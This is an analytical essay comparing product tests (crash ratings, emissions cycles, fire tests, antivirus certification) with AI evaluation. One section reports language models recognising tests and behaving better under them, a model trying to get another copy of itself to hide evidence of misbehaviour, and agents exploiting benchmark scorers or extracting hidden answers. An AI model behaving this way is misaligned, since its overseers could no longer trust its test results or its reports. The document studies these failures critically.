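Each new test has tended to reveal another gap in protection. In *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses in driver- and passenger-side IIHS small overlap tests*, Mueller and Nolan (2016) noticed that belts and airbags sometimes restrained the driver poorly when the car hit the barrier on the passenger's side. Airbags and better belts had also spread much faster in front seats, where the frontal tests used dummies, than in back seats, where they used none. IIHS's *New crash test spotlights lagging protection for rear passengers* cites crash research in which people in the back often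 had worse injuries than those in front. In 2022, the institute added a second dummy, seated behind the driver.

Side crashes followed the same pattern. The original side test, from 2003, used a 3,300-pound barrier at 31 miles per hour, and the 2021 version uses a 4,200-pound barrier at 37. Since energy is half the mass times the square of the speed, the ratio is

(4,200/3,300) × (37/31)² ≈ 1.8,

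or about 80 per cent more energy. In IIHS's *Small SUVs struggle in new, tougher side test*, all 20 vehicles had good ratings under the old version. Only one of them, the 2021 Mazda CX-5, earned a good rating under the new one, as CBS News reported. A regulator with only the old test would have seen 20 equally safe cars.

### Whether better ratings mean fewer deaths

The strongest evidence for crash tests is how vehicles perform on the road. IIHS (2025) lists the differences researchers have found between vehicles with good and poor ratings.

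| Test | Outcome on the road | Good rating compared with poor |
|---|---|---|
| Original moderate overlap | Driver's death in a head-on crash with a similar vehicle | 46% lower |
| Original side | Driver's death in a crash on the left side | 70% lower |
| Driver-side small overlap | Driver's death in any frontal crash | 12% lower |
| Roof strength | Death or serious injury in a rollover | 34% lower |
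| Head restraints and seats | Neck injury in a rear impact | 15% lower |

The 12 per cent figure comes from Teoh and Monfort (2023), *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*. They used frontal crashes from 2012 to 2020 and, for each rating, divided the number of drivers killed by the number involved in police-recorded crashes. They controlled for driver age and sex, vehicle type and weight, and the number of vehicles in the crash. An acceptable rating was associated with an 11 per cent lower risk of death than a poor one. For a marginal rating, the difference was 5 per cent and could have been due to chance.

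Federal records don't identify small overlap crashes, so the study had to include frontal crashes that the test doesn't simulate. As an illustration, if small overlap crashes caused a quarter of the deaths and the redesigns helped in no others, the 12 per cent overall reduction would correspond to a reduction of nearly half (0.12/0.25 = 0.48) in the crashes that the test targets. However, the redesigns may also have helped in other crashes. The top boundary of the scale, between good and acceptable, separates cars with almost the same death risk.

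Crash ratings can be misleading when comparing cars of different weights. When a 1,200-kilogram car and an 1,800-kilogram car collide head-on at a combined speed of 100 km/h, the lighter car's speed changes by about 60 km/h and the heavier car's by about 40 km/h. People in the lighter car are worse off even if both cars have the same rating, so IIHS warns buyers not to compare frontal ratings across weight classes. Its side ratings can be compared across weight classes because the same barrier hits every vehicle.

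Vehicle age is harder to account for. Good ratings became more common over time, so cars with them tend to be newer and to have other improvements. Teoh and Monfort don't list vehicle age among their controls, so those improvements may account for part of the 12 per cent. Buyers who look up safety ratings may also drive more carefully, although counting deaths per crash rather than per car removes some of that effect. IIHS's *Vehicles that earn good side-impact ratings have lower driver death risk* (2011) explains that the 70 per cent figure for side crashes comes from a comparison of only vehicles with side airbags, so it can't simply reflect whether a car had them.

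European evidence supports the same conclusion. The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) awards stars for crash safety. Lie and Tingvall (2002) studied collisions between cars and found that those with three or four stars were about 30 per cent safer, for severe and fatal injuries, than cars with two stars or no rating. They found no significant difference in minor injuries, and the relationship was not necessarily as strong for individual models. Later comparisons, which adjusted for weight, found that the risk of serious or fatal injury was 23 per cent lower (plus or minus 8 percentage points) in five-star cars than in two-star cars. Comparing the occupants of two cars in the same collision also controls for most differences in speed.

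The measurements behind a crash rating can remain useful even after most cars earn the top rating. *The association between data collected in IIHS side crash tests and real-world driver death risk* found that 10 centimetres less intrusion at the pillar between the doors was associated with a 30 per cent lower risk of death. The measurements in the study predicted deaths even though, for most of them, at least three-quarters of the vehicles were already within the limits for a good rating. A regulator that publishes only whether a car passed leaves this information out.

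IIHS (2026) estimates that its crash tests saved 48,352 lives in the United States between 1999 and 2024. Its researchers calculated how many more people would have died if the share of vehicles with good ratings had never risen. This method attributes every improvement to the tests, even those that carmakers would have made anyway because of new laws, lawsuits or cheaper airbags. The true number is therefore probably lower, but it would have to be many times lower for the tests to look like a failure.

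### Automatic braking, where the test includes a perception system

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) uses cameras, radar or both to detect an obstacle and brake if the driver doesn't. Testers drive the car towards a dummy vehicle or dummy pedestrian and record how much it slows. IIHS has rated how well cars brake for other vehicles since 2013 and for pedestrians since 2019.

The equipment clearly works. According to IIHS, AEB halves police-recorded front-to-rear crashes, and systems that detect pedestrians reduce pedestrian crashes by a quarter. But these figures compare cars that have the equipment with cars that don't. IIHS says nobody has yet established, for either kind of braking, whether cars that score well in the test avoid more crashes than cars that score badly. In Kane's terms, the extrapolation from score to road has good support for crash ratings and almost none for braking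 ratings. A certificate for camera software would also start with almost no support for that extrapolation.

The first pedestrian tests took place only in daylight. An IIHS study then showed that most available systems worked poorly in the dark, when most fatal pedestrian crashes happen. The institute therefore added a night test in 2022 and combined it with the daytime test in 2024. That year it also added higher speeds, motorcycles and large trucks to its vehicle test.

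A pedestrian's clothing can also affect automatic braking. In night-time trials that the institute published in early 2025, a Honda CR-V and a Mazda CX-5 failed to stop for a dummy wearing reflective strips like those on road workers' jackets, while a Subaru Forester avoided nearly every collision. Strips that help drivers see a person can apparently make that person harder for some systems to recognise.

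Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, describe a related problem, in which a pedestrian detector trained on summer images has to recognize people in winter coats. Cleaning up the image or adding a backup sensor wouldn't solve it, because nothing is wrong with the image. They also consider it impossible to validate such a system across all its operating conditions, because the possible inputs are so varied.

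American regulators have since made automatic braking a legal requirement. The federal road safety agency issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127 in 2024, and most new cars and light trucks must comply from September 2029. A carmakers' association challenged the rule in court in January 2025. Almost all new American cars already have automatic braking under a voluntary agreement, so the rule matters mainly because it sets how well the equipment must work. It covers pedestrians in darkness as well as daylight, and it specifies ranges of test speeds, so carmakers have less to gain from tuning a system to one speed. Euro NCAP's 2026 protocols similarly add variations around its standard braking scenarios.

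### How much of this a camera score would share

Crash ratings have stayed informative partly because a car can't do well in a crash test without being strong where the barrier hits it. Toyota could leave the passenger's side of the RAV4 weaker, but it couldn't have kept the driver's footwell intact without a structure that would also protect a real driver. In terms of Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, making the car safer is the way to earn the score with the least effort, at least for the crash in the test.

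*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that the comparison with AI fails here because engineers understand what determines the outcome of a crash, while nobody has a comparable theory for neural networks. Engineers can therefore expect a car that withstands a crash at 100 kilometres per hour to withstand the same crash at any lower speed. To illustrate this, the researchers took 160 harmful requests from a safety benchmark, reworded the instructions around each in 20 ways without changing the meaning, and tried them on 11 language models. Most models' safety scores varied by at least 5 percentage points across the rewordings, and one model's varied by as much as 20.

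Stanovsky and colleagues overstate the contrast somewhat. Physics gave engineers no grounds to conclude that a car with a good result at 40 per cent overlap would do well at 25 per cent, and many didn't. Engineers can use theory to generalise across some variables, such as speed, but they still have to test other kinds of crash. Stanovsky and colleagues also tested language models, not cameras. Even so, automatic braking shows that the distinction is real, because physics lets engineers generalise about the brakes but not about detection. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so brakes that stop a car in time from 60 kilometres per hour will do so from 40 under the same conditions. Detection follows no such rule, so a network that finds a person in black may miss one in reflective strips. A supplier could also train the network on the outline of the test dummy much more cheaply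 than a carmaker can strengthen a body shell.

A camera score could share only part of the second advantage, a count of what happens on the road. Police and hospitals record deaths regardless of any testing, but they don't record whether a camera failed to detect the person, so an authority would also need data from the vehicle. It would need many crashes too, because detecting a 12 per cent difference in risk by the usual statistical standards takes roughly 1,000 deaths in one group of cars and 900 in an equally exposed group. Teoh and Monfort's study appeared 11 years after the small overlap test began. A supplier can replace a camera's software several times in one year, so the version that passed the test may no longer be in use by the time there are enough crashes to judge it.

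A camera score has the most to gain from revising the test. A laboratory could add snow or reflective clothing to a set of images in weeks, whereas IIHS waited 18 years to toughen its side test and 27 to put a dummy in the back seat for its moderate overlap test. But IIHS can change its tests on its own authority, and a car that does badly in a new one loses an award but stays on sale. A legal pass mark takes longer to change, and suppliers would keep building cameras for the old test conditions until a revised standard took effect.

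## Products that behave differently under test: vehicle emissions and AI models

A car's body shell is as strong on the road as it is in the laboratory, but its engine software can run the engine differently during a test. If it does, the test shows only how the car behaves in tests. European emissions rules relied on a fixed laboratory test for decades. Carmakers found many lawful ways to prepare for it, but Volkswagen illegally used software that detected it. Some AI language models now recognise tests too, apparently without anyone having intended this.

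### A test that carmakers knew second by second

The New European Driving Cycle (NEDC) was the EU's official test of emissions and fuel consumption until a new procedure began to replace it in 2017. A driver ran the car on rollers and followed a published speed pattern, which consisted of four identical slow city sequences and then a faster stretch that briefly reached 120 kilometres per hour. The test took just under 20 minutes, covered about 11 kilometres, and used gentler acceleration than most drivers do.

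The rules gave carmakers a lot of room to lower the result without improving the car:

- The rollers had to imitate the car's air and tyre resistance. Carmakers measured that resistance themselves, on a specially prepared car with favourable tyres.
- The test weight left out optional equipment.
- The laboratory could be as warm as 30°C, which reduces friction in an engine that starts cold.
- The battery could start fully charged, so the engine did not have to burn fuel to recharge it.
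- The carmaker could declare a carbon dioxide (CO2) figure up to 4 per cent below the measured one.

If five such choices each lower the result by 3 per cent, together they lower it by about 14 per cent (1 − 0.97⁵). These choices broke no rules and did not change the car that customers bought.

### How the gap grew

A car's CO2 emissions are proportional to the fuel it burns, so drivers' fuel records show what it emits on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, has used records that German drivers enter on a website called Spritmonitor to calculate

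gap = (road emissions / official emissions) − 1.

*On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) reports that the gap between test and real-world fuel consumption was 4 per cent for cars registered in 2001 and peaked at around 37 per cent for those registered in 2016. An earlier ICCT estimate, cited in Carsales' *Test v real-world fuel consumption gap widens*, was 42 per cent. Spritmonitor covers mostly private cars, and company cars tend to be larger, which may explain part of the difference.

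The EU adopted binding limits on the average official CO2 emissions of each carmaker's new cars in 2009. The gap between official and real-world emissions was already about 18 per cent by then, so those limits can't have caused all of it. But carmakers had accepted a voluntary target in 1998, and several countries taxed cars by their official CO2 figure, so carmakers had reason to lower that figure before the limits became law.

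ICCT's *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values* (2024) compares cars built in 2009 and 2022. Official emissions fell from 146 to 118 grams per kilometre, while road emissions fell only from 172 to 162. If each fall counts as a gain, the formula for score inflation subtracts the road gain of 10 grams from the official gain of 28, which leaves 18 grams of inflation, or nearly two-thirds of the apparent improvement.

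Some of those 18 grams may have causes other than gaming, such as faster driving or more use of air conditioning. But driving habits can't explain most of the gap, because changing the test removed most of it within a year.

### A better test, and a gap that began to grow again

The Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP) replaced the NEDC between 2017 and 2020. It is still a laboratory test on rollers, but it lasts 30 minutes, covers twice the distance, reaches higher speeds and counts the weight of optional equipment. The ICCT found that, for cars registered in 2018, the gap between official and real-world CO2 emissions was 33 per cent under the old test and 8 per cent under the new one.

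The new test narrowed the gap by raising the official figures. The ICCT treats a WLTP figure as 1.21 times its NEDC equivalent, so a car rated at 120 grams under the NEDC would be rated at about 145 under the WLTP. If the car emits 160 grams on the road under both tests, its gap drops from 33 to 10 per cent with no change in its actual emissions.

Before the change, the ICCT expected the WLTP to halve the gap, but one of its directors warned that "new loopholes" in the procedure could let the gap widen again, as CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017) reported. The gap shrank by more than the ICCT had forecast, but then widened, as the director had warned. ICCT studies estimated the WLTP gap at about 8 per cent for 2018 and 14 per cent for 2022. After revising their method, Díaz and colleagues put it at 11 to 12 per cent for 2021 to 2023, still rising.

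The 8 per cent starting point may have been artificially low. The EU planned to set later CO2 targets as percentage cuts from carmakers' first WLTP results, so carmakers briefly had a reason to report high values. In 2018 the European Commission warned that some were declaring WLTP values higher than they had measured. If so, part of the later growth came from carmakers no longer inflating their figures. Companies can distort the same measure in either direction, depending on how the regulator uses it.

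### What the fuel meters recorded

The carmakers' association ACEA told Euractiv that the consumer data was "not fully representative" (*Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*). It said the only official source was the on-board fuel meter, which the EU has required in new cars since 2021. These meters record a car's lifetime fuel use and distance, and carmakers and national authorities pass the readings to the Commission.

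The meters showed a larger gap. Díaz and colleagues analysed readings from 7.8 million cars and found that ordinary combustion cars and hybrids registered in 2021 emitted 18 per cent more than their official figures, and those registered in 2023 emitted 19 per cent more. The Commission's first results for 2021, reported in Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions*, used far fewer cars and showed gaps of 23.7 per cent for petrol and 18.1 per cent for diesel.

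The rise in the gap from 18 to 19 per cent is less certain than the size of the gap. The data cover 42 per cent of the cars registered in 2021 but only 13 per cent of those from 2023, and the later sample probably contains too many expensive models. Díaz and colleagues corrected for this by weighting each type of car by its sales, which lowered the 2023 gap by about three points. The European Environment Agency has since published readings from 9 million cars registered up to 2024.

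### Plug-in hybrids

A plug-in hybrid has a battery that its owner can charge from the mains and an engine for longer trips. Its official CO2 figure depends on how much of the driving regulators assume is electric. Suppose the car emits 150 grams per kilometre when running on the engine and none when running on the battery. If regulators assume that 80 per cent of driving is electric, the official figure is 0.2 × 150, or 30 grams per kilometre. If only 20 per cent of driving is electric, the actual average is 0.8 × 150, or 120 grams.

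Those shares are close to the ones in Techno-Science's *Plug-in hybrids*, a report on an ICCT study of about 920,000 cars. Between 2021 and 2023, the average official figure for new plug-in hybrids fell from 37 to 29 grams, while road emissions rose from about 130 to 134. The official calculation assumes that a longer electric range means more electric driving, but the electric share in the data fell even though newer models have longer ranges.

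This is one of the clearest cases of a score improving while the product gets slightly worse. Carmakers could improve the score by fitting a bigger battery, because the formula counted charging that never took place. They did not have to cheat or even prepare specially for the test.

Plug-in hybrids registered in 2024 emitted six times as much on the road as in the official test, 145 grams against 24, according to T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*. T&E is a campaign group, but its figures come from the official fuel meters. The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating* adds that these cars emitted only about 14 per cent less than ordinary ones. In 2025, after these cars were registered, the EU began to correct the share of driving it assumes is electric. It plans a second correction for 2027, which carmakers want it to cancel.

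Plug-in hybrids also distort the EU's overall emissions record. Díaz and colleagues estimate that between 2018 and 2023 the official emissions of new cars, excluding zero-emission models, fell by 16 per cent, while their emissions on the road fell by 1 per cent. Nearly all the real reduction in those years came from people buying battery-electric cars.

### Who pays for gaming

Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who benefits when firms game corrective policies*, found what they call startling increases in the gaming of EU carbon ratings, and then simulated its effects on the market. Their results challenge the assumption that the buyer pays for gaming because the car burns more fuel than advertised.

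In their model, gaming leads buyers to choose the wrong car. But it also lets carmakers comply cheaply, and competition makes them pass part of the saving on to buyers through lower prices. For a significant range of assumptions, the harm from bad choices is an order of magnitude smaller than the effect on prices. Buyers therefore come out ahead under a strict policy, even if they believe the false figures. This result comes from simulations and depends particularly on how much of the saving carmakers pass on.

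If buyers and carmakers both gain, the loss is shared by everyone affected by the extra CO2 and by governments that tax or subsidise cars by their official figures. A camera rule could have a similar effect. Drivers would get a cheaper car, and pedestrians would be hurt when its camera missed them. A regulator therefore can't count on dissatisfied customers to expose an inflated score.

Reynaert and Sallee also found that a corrective policy roughly triples a single firm's gain from gaming when all the others are honest. An honest carmaker has to spend money on real improvements, while a rival that games the test gets the same official result for less.

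### How Volkswagen's software recognised the test

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Volkswagen's diesel cars had equipment that could remove most of these gases, but in some models running it used extra fuel and put more strain on the soot filter, and in others it consumed a fluid that the owner had to refill. Volkswagen programmed the cars to use the equipment fully only during an official test.

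The US Environmental Protection Agency reported in its September 2015 notice of violation that the software monitored the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. A car on rollers can travel for miles without anyone turning the wheel. In a 2017 paper, Contag and colleagues analysed the engine software and found that it also compared the distance driven over time with stored profiles of official test cycles. The car stayed in its clean mode as long as the drive matched a profile, and the software switched to a road mode once the drive no longer matched any of them.

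In road mode the cars emitted 10 to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides, depending on the model and the kind of driving. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. It was a defeat device, a design feature that detects test conditions and changes the product's behaviour in them. It was easy to build because the regulator had published the exact pattern the software needed to recognise.

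Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy almost by accident. The ICCT had hired them to measure emissions from diesel cars on American roads, expecting cleaner results than in Europe. They fitted three cars with portable instruments. A Volkswagen Jetta exceeded the US limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and a Passat by a factor of 5 to 20. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, which showed that a diesel car could meet it in ordinary driving.

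Both Volkswagens passed when California's regulator gave them the standard laboratory test. Repeating that test, even in other laboratories or with better instruments, would not have caught the problem, because the cars' emissions were low during the test. Volkswagen first offered technical explanations and a software update. In September 2015, when the American authorities were refusing to approve its 2016 diesel models, it admitted that the cars were programmed to behave differently under test.

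European law had banned defeat devices since 2007 but allowed exceptions to protect the engine. Several carmakers used the exception to reduce exhaust cleaning outside a range of mild temperatures that included those used in laboratory tests. The EU's Court of Justice later interpreted the exception narrowly, ruling that it doesn't cover reductions that operate during most of the year. For years before that ruling, a carmaker could say it had broken no rule even if its cars were dirty on most days.

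### What road testing did to nitrogen oxides

In 2017 the EU added a road test, known as Real Driving Emissions (RDE), to type approval. A tester drives the car on public roads for 90 to 120 minutes while portable instruments measure its exhaust. The rules set ranges for speed, temperature, altitude and the mix of city, country and motorway driving. They don't prescribe a route or a speed for each second, so software can no longer recognise the test by matching a stored pattern.

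The laboratory limit for diesel cars stayed at 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. The Real Driving Emissions (RDE) test at first allowed 2.1 times that limit on the road (168 milligrams), then 1.43 times (about 114 milligrams) for new models from 2020. The later margin was meant to cover errors in the portable instruments, and the EU has since reduced it again.

Before RDE, diesel cars that met the 80-milligram limit in the laboratory commonly emitted several times as much on the road. Independent road measurements of cars approved under RDE have mostly found them near or below the limit. The remaining gap is largely in driving the test covers poorly, such as short city trips with a cold engine, hard acceleration, very cold weather, and the periods when the soot filter burns itself clean. Carmakers still know the test's boundaries and have less reason to control emissions outside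 them.

The same carmakers had to meet nitrogen oxide limits on the road but CO2 limits only in the laboratory. Road emissions of nitrogen oxides fell, while the gap between laboratory and road CO2 emissions started to grow again within a few years of the introduction of a much better laboratory test. This isn't a controlled experiment, because the road test arrived amid a scandal and enormous fines, and engineers already knew how to clean diesel exhaust but had no equivalent device for removing CO2. Still, I think it is the best evidence from any industry that making a laboratory test more realistic does less than measuring the product in use.

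### Language models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests using a few sensors and some stored profiles. A large language model, trained on a huge amount of text, can use many more clues, which may include an oddly convenient temptation, a fictional company or a question in the style of a known benchmark. An AI model's recognition that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness.

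Researchers can observe some of a model's awareness that it is being tested, because many models write out their reasoning before they answer. In September 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI published a joint study of models that secretly break rules. In one experimental training run, the rate of this evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. The study also found evidence that the awareness causes models to behave differently. They took fewer covert actions when their reasoning treated the situation as a test, and more when it didn't.

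Suppose that a model breaks a rule in 1 per cent of cases when it recognises a test and in 10 per cent when it does not, and that it never mistakes real use for a test. The table shows the rate of rule-breaking that a tester would measure.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Violations in the test | Violations in real use |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.8% | 10% |
| 20.6% | 8.1% | 10% |
| 90% | 1.9% | 10% |

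At 20.6 per cent the distortion is modest enough for a tester to tolerate, but at 90 per cent the model looks five times safer than it is. A tester who watched only the violation rate would see steady improvement down the table.

A model's written reasoning does not reliably show whether it is aware of being tested. The model can mention a test in passing and act no differently, or change its behavior in response to signs of a test without writing about them.

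Reports from 2026 describe the same behaviour in newer systems. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and observed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment". METR had also learned from OpenAI of incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the bad behaviour was so visible, because that suggested OpenAI's monitoring would catch worse. It would become more worried if future models showed much less of it, since they might have learned to avoid detection. If METR is right, a falling failure rate in a safety test could mean either that models are behaving better or that they are hiding more. An evaluator needs access to the developer's internal systems to tell which, but certification based on a pass mark counts every fall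 as an improvement.

### Agents that exploit the scorer

An AI agent with software tools may be able to affect the test itself. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) describes agents working on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts on the web. After processing about 30 million tokens, or fragments of text, some began to recognise that they were being tested and searched online for the benchmark's specification.

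METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much cheating can distort a measurement. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

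| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

The first and last estimates differ by a factor of at least 24, although they come from the same runs. Leaving out the doubtful attempts also affects the result. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two, fails two and cheats on six. Its success rate is 20 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 80 per cent if it counts as success, and 50 per cent if the tester drops those six tasks, which leaves only four. When METR dropped the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of its most informative long tasks.

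The usual rule's figure of 11.3 hours may also be wrong. It is too low if the model could have done some of the tasks on which it cheated, and too high if METR missed some cheating and counted it as success. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other evidence that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, so the benchmark added little in this case.

The weakness often lies in the benchmark. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, describes an AI coding agent that found 219 flaws in ten popular agent benchmarks. On nine of the ten, the agent built a way to get a near-perfect score without solving any tasks. The most damaging flaws came from basic design choices, such as letting the tested agent work in the same environment as the program that marks it.

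Those results show that agents can exploit flaws when told to look for them, but not how often they do so in ordinary tests. Wang and colleagues cite METR's finding that two 2025 models exploited the scoring unprompted in more than 30 per cent of runs. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, adds that the rate reached 100 per cent on certain tasks where the model could see how the scoring worked.

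The developers of IQuest-Coder, a coding model, claimed a score of 81.4 per cent on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* explains that the test environment mistakenly included the projects' later history, and that the model copied solutions from it. Roughly a quarter of the model's correct answers came from that history, so without them its score would have been about 61 per cent. The model had beaten much larger competitors and attracted a lot of attention before anyone noticed the error.

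Repairs helped only where the benchmark was well designed. Wang and colleagues had a second agent patch each benchmark, which stopped almost every original exploit from working. When they ran the search again, they found new exploits, and the share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four of the ten benchmarks. Three rounds of patching brought the share below 10 per cent on those four, and to zero on two of them. Zero means only that this search found no more exploits, just as a model's robust accuracy under one attack does not guarantee its accuracy under another.

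### Nobody has to build the switch

In both the Volkswagen case and the AI cases, a product does better in the test than in use, but the causes differ. Engineers wrote Volkswagen's switch, so investigators could find it in the code, ask who had ordered it and require the company to remove it. A language model may learn to recognise tests during ordinary training, either because its training text describes many benchmarks or because developers reward it for success in artificial tasks that resemble later tests. Investigators may then find no line of code responsible and nobody who intended the result.

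Behaviour that changes under test is harder to remove from an AI model than from Volkswagen's cars, where engineers could have ended it by deleting the software switch. A developer could penalise a model whenever it writes that it is being tested, but the model might only stop writing this and still behave differently during tests. METR praised OpenAI for not training against the model's written reasoning, because such training puts pressure on a model to hide its intentions.

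How the behaviour arose also matters for the law, because a ban on defeat devices applies to a feature that somebody put into the product. A developer whose model learned the same behaviour in training could truthfully say that it had installed no such feature. A rule for AI would have to apply to the difference in behaviour between test and use, whatever its origin.

The AI evidence is weaker in one respect. Volkswagen's software detected the test in order to change the car's emissions, so detection always meant cheating. A language model can recognise a test without behaving differently, so its rate of evaluation awareness doesn't measure how far its score is inflated. To measure that, researchers need to compare what the model does when it recognises a test with what it does otherwise, as Apollo Research and OpenAI did.

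### What this means for a camera

The camera software in the invented rule probably can't recognise a test in this sense. A typical detector takes a fixed-size image and returns the positions of any pedestrians. It doesn't write out its reasoning, and it can't look up the benchmark or interfere with the program that scores its output. The findings about evaluation awareness come from language models, and there is little reason to extend them to such a detector.

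A network can behave differently in a test without having any concept of a test. If it has learned to filter out the texture of the test's artificial fog, that texture triggers the different behavior, as the motionless steering wheel did in Volkswagen's cars. The supplier may not have planned this or know about it.

A supplier could also deliberately install a switch outside the neural network. The car's computer has data on where the car is, whether its wheels are turning and whether the images agree with its other sensors. If a laboratory plays recorded images into a stationary car, the software could use this data to detect the test and switch to a slower, more careful detector that would drain too much power in daily use. An inspector who examined only the neural network would miss the switch.

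The distinction between cameras and language models may not last, because some developers are building driving systems that combine the two. The language model describes the scene and reasons about what to do. Such a system could, in principle, detect that it is being tested, for example when the same dummy pedestrian crosses the same empty track three times.

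## Choosing the specimen, the tester and the published result

Volkswagen's software detected when a car was being tested. The company put the same software in its test cars and in the cars it sold, so anyone with a customer's car could find it. Other companies have misled regulators and buyers without such software, often when the test itself was sound. They have done so by preparing a special specimen, departing from the test procedure, publishing only their best result or picking a lenient tester.

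### The wall that Celotex tested

In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. It spread up the outside of the building mainly through cladding panels with a polyethylene core, and the plastic foam insulation behind them contributed. *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024), a volume of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report, examines how manufacturers tested these products and sold them for tall buildings.

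Government guidance gave builders two main ways to use insulation on buildings over 18 metres high. They could choose a material of limited combustibility, which ruled out plastic foam, or show that the whole wall had passed a large fire test called BS 8414. For this test, a laboratory builds a section of wall, lights a fire at its foot and measures the temperature further up. A pass covers only the exact combination of materials tested.

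The insulation manufacturer Celotex wanted to sell its foam for tall buildings, as its competitor Kingspan already did. Celotex staff estimated that a wall containing the foam had a less than 50 per cent chance of passing a fire test with aluminium composite cladding, the general type used on Grenfell, and an 80 per cent chance with panels that hardly burn. They chose the panels that hardly burn, but the wall failed in February 2014 when flames rose above the test rig after 26 minutes.

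For a second test in May, Celotex replaced most of the 8-millimetre cladding with 12-millimetre panels. It also added 6-millimetre boards of magnesium oxide, which doesn't burn, around the temperature sensors that would decide the result. Thinner cladding over these boards kept the wall's surface as even as possible. The wall passed, and Celotex sold the foam for tall buildings under a new name, RS5000, leaving the boards out of its drawings and marketing.

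Celotex tested the same foam that it sold, but the protection around the foam on the rig differed from the description buyers read. The inquiry concluded that the officer in charge of the test at BRE, the laboratory, knew about the boards, although he denied it. BRE's procedures required staff to compare the rig with the drawings, which would have exposed the difference, but the officer said staff didn't normally use the checklists for this. A body representing council building inspectors then issued a certificate for RS5000. Inside Housing reported that Celotex gave this certificate to the cladding subcontractor for Grenfell, and that the official who approved the building's refurbishment had seen it.

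After the fire, Celotex commissioned another test of the wall as its literature had described it, and the wall passed in April 2018. The hidden boards may therefore have been unnecessary. However, this was a single test commissioned by the company, and the cladding tested was much safer than Grenfell's, so the result is not evidence that the foam was suitable there.

Arconic, which made Grenfell Tower's cladding panels, could choose between two specimens. Builders either riveted the panels flat to a frame or, as at Grenfell, hung them on rails after a fabricator had folded them into shallow boxes called cassettes. A French laboratory tested both forms in December 2004, and the cassettes did far worse. Arconic didn't give that result to the British Board of Agrément, a commercial certifier, whose 2008 certificate treated the two forms alike.

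### Antivirus software with the engines swapped

AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin, three laboratories that test antivirus software, found a similar substitution in 2015. The Chinese company Qihoo 360 sold a product with four detection engines. Every copy it submitted for testing had an engine licensed from a rival, Bitdefender, turned on and Qihoo's own engine turned off. As far as the laboratories could determine, users in its main markets received the opposite settings, which gave them considerably less protection and probably more false alarms.

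Users could turn on the Bitdefender engine themselves, but most people never change such settings, so laboratories usually insist on testing the defaults. The Register's *CHEATER! Test labs out AV vendor for using rival's engine* (2015) reported that all three laboratories withdrew Qihoo's certifications for that year. Qihoo denied sending them a different version of its software and announced that it would leave their tests, according to South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute*. The laboratories said Qihoo had already confirmed to them that the engine settings differed. Both statements could be true if the program was the same and only its settings had changed, but users who kept the defaults still wouldn't have had the protection that was tested.

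Qihoo accused two competitors, Baidu and Tencent, in return. The laboratories found that those companies' products contained markers naming test laboratories, which looked like signs of a defeat device. But they found no evidence that the markers gave either product a significant advantage, and both companies had good reasons for including them.

### Broken procedures in Japanese car certification

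Daihatsu, a Japanese carmaker owned by Toyota, admitted in April 2023 that it had altered door linings for side crash tests, which made them less likely to break into sharp edges. The cars on sale didn't have this change. In December, an independent committee reported 174 further irregularities affecting 64 current and past models. In some crash tests, staff had used a timer to set off the airbags because the electronic control unit wasn't ready. Those tests could measure how well an airbag protected a dummy, but not whether the car would fire it in time.

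The committee found that staff worked to very tight and rigid development schedules and felt they had to pass each test at the first attempt. Managers had little contact with the people doing the tests, and few others in the company could check their work. The earliest case dated from 1989, and irregularities became more common after 2014. Daihatsu stopped shipping all its models while the transport ministry investigated.

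The ministry withdrew approval from three small trucks because of serious violations. But by April 2024 it had confirmed that all the Daihatsu models then in production met the safety standards. The main exception during the investigation was two related models whose doors might not unlock after a side crash. Daihatsu recalled about 320,000 of them.

The ministry also asked other manufacturers to check their records, and in June 2024 Toyota, Honda, Mazda, Suzuki and Yamaha reported irregularities. Some had made a test harder than the rules required. In one rear-impact test, Toyota used a barrier weighing 1,800 kilograms instead of 1,100. The heavier barrier carries about 64 per cent more energy at the same speed. Mazda, by contrast, had changed engine software for power tests. The ministry later checked the affected models still in production and found that they met the standards.

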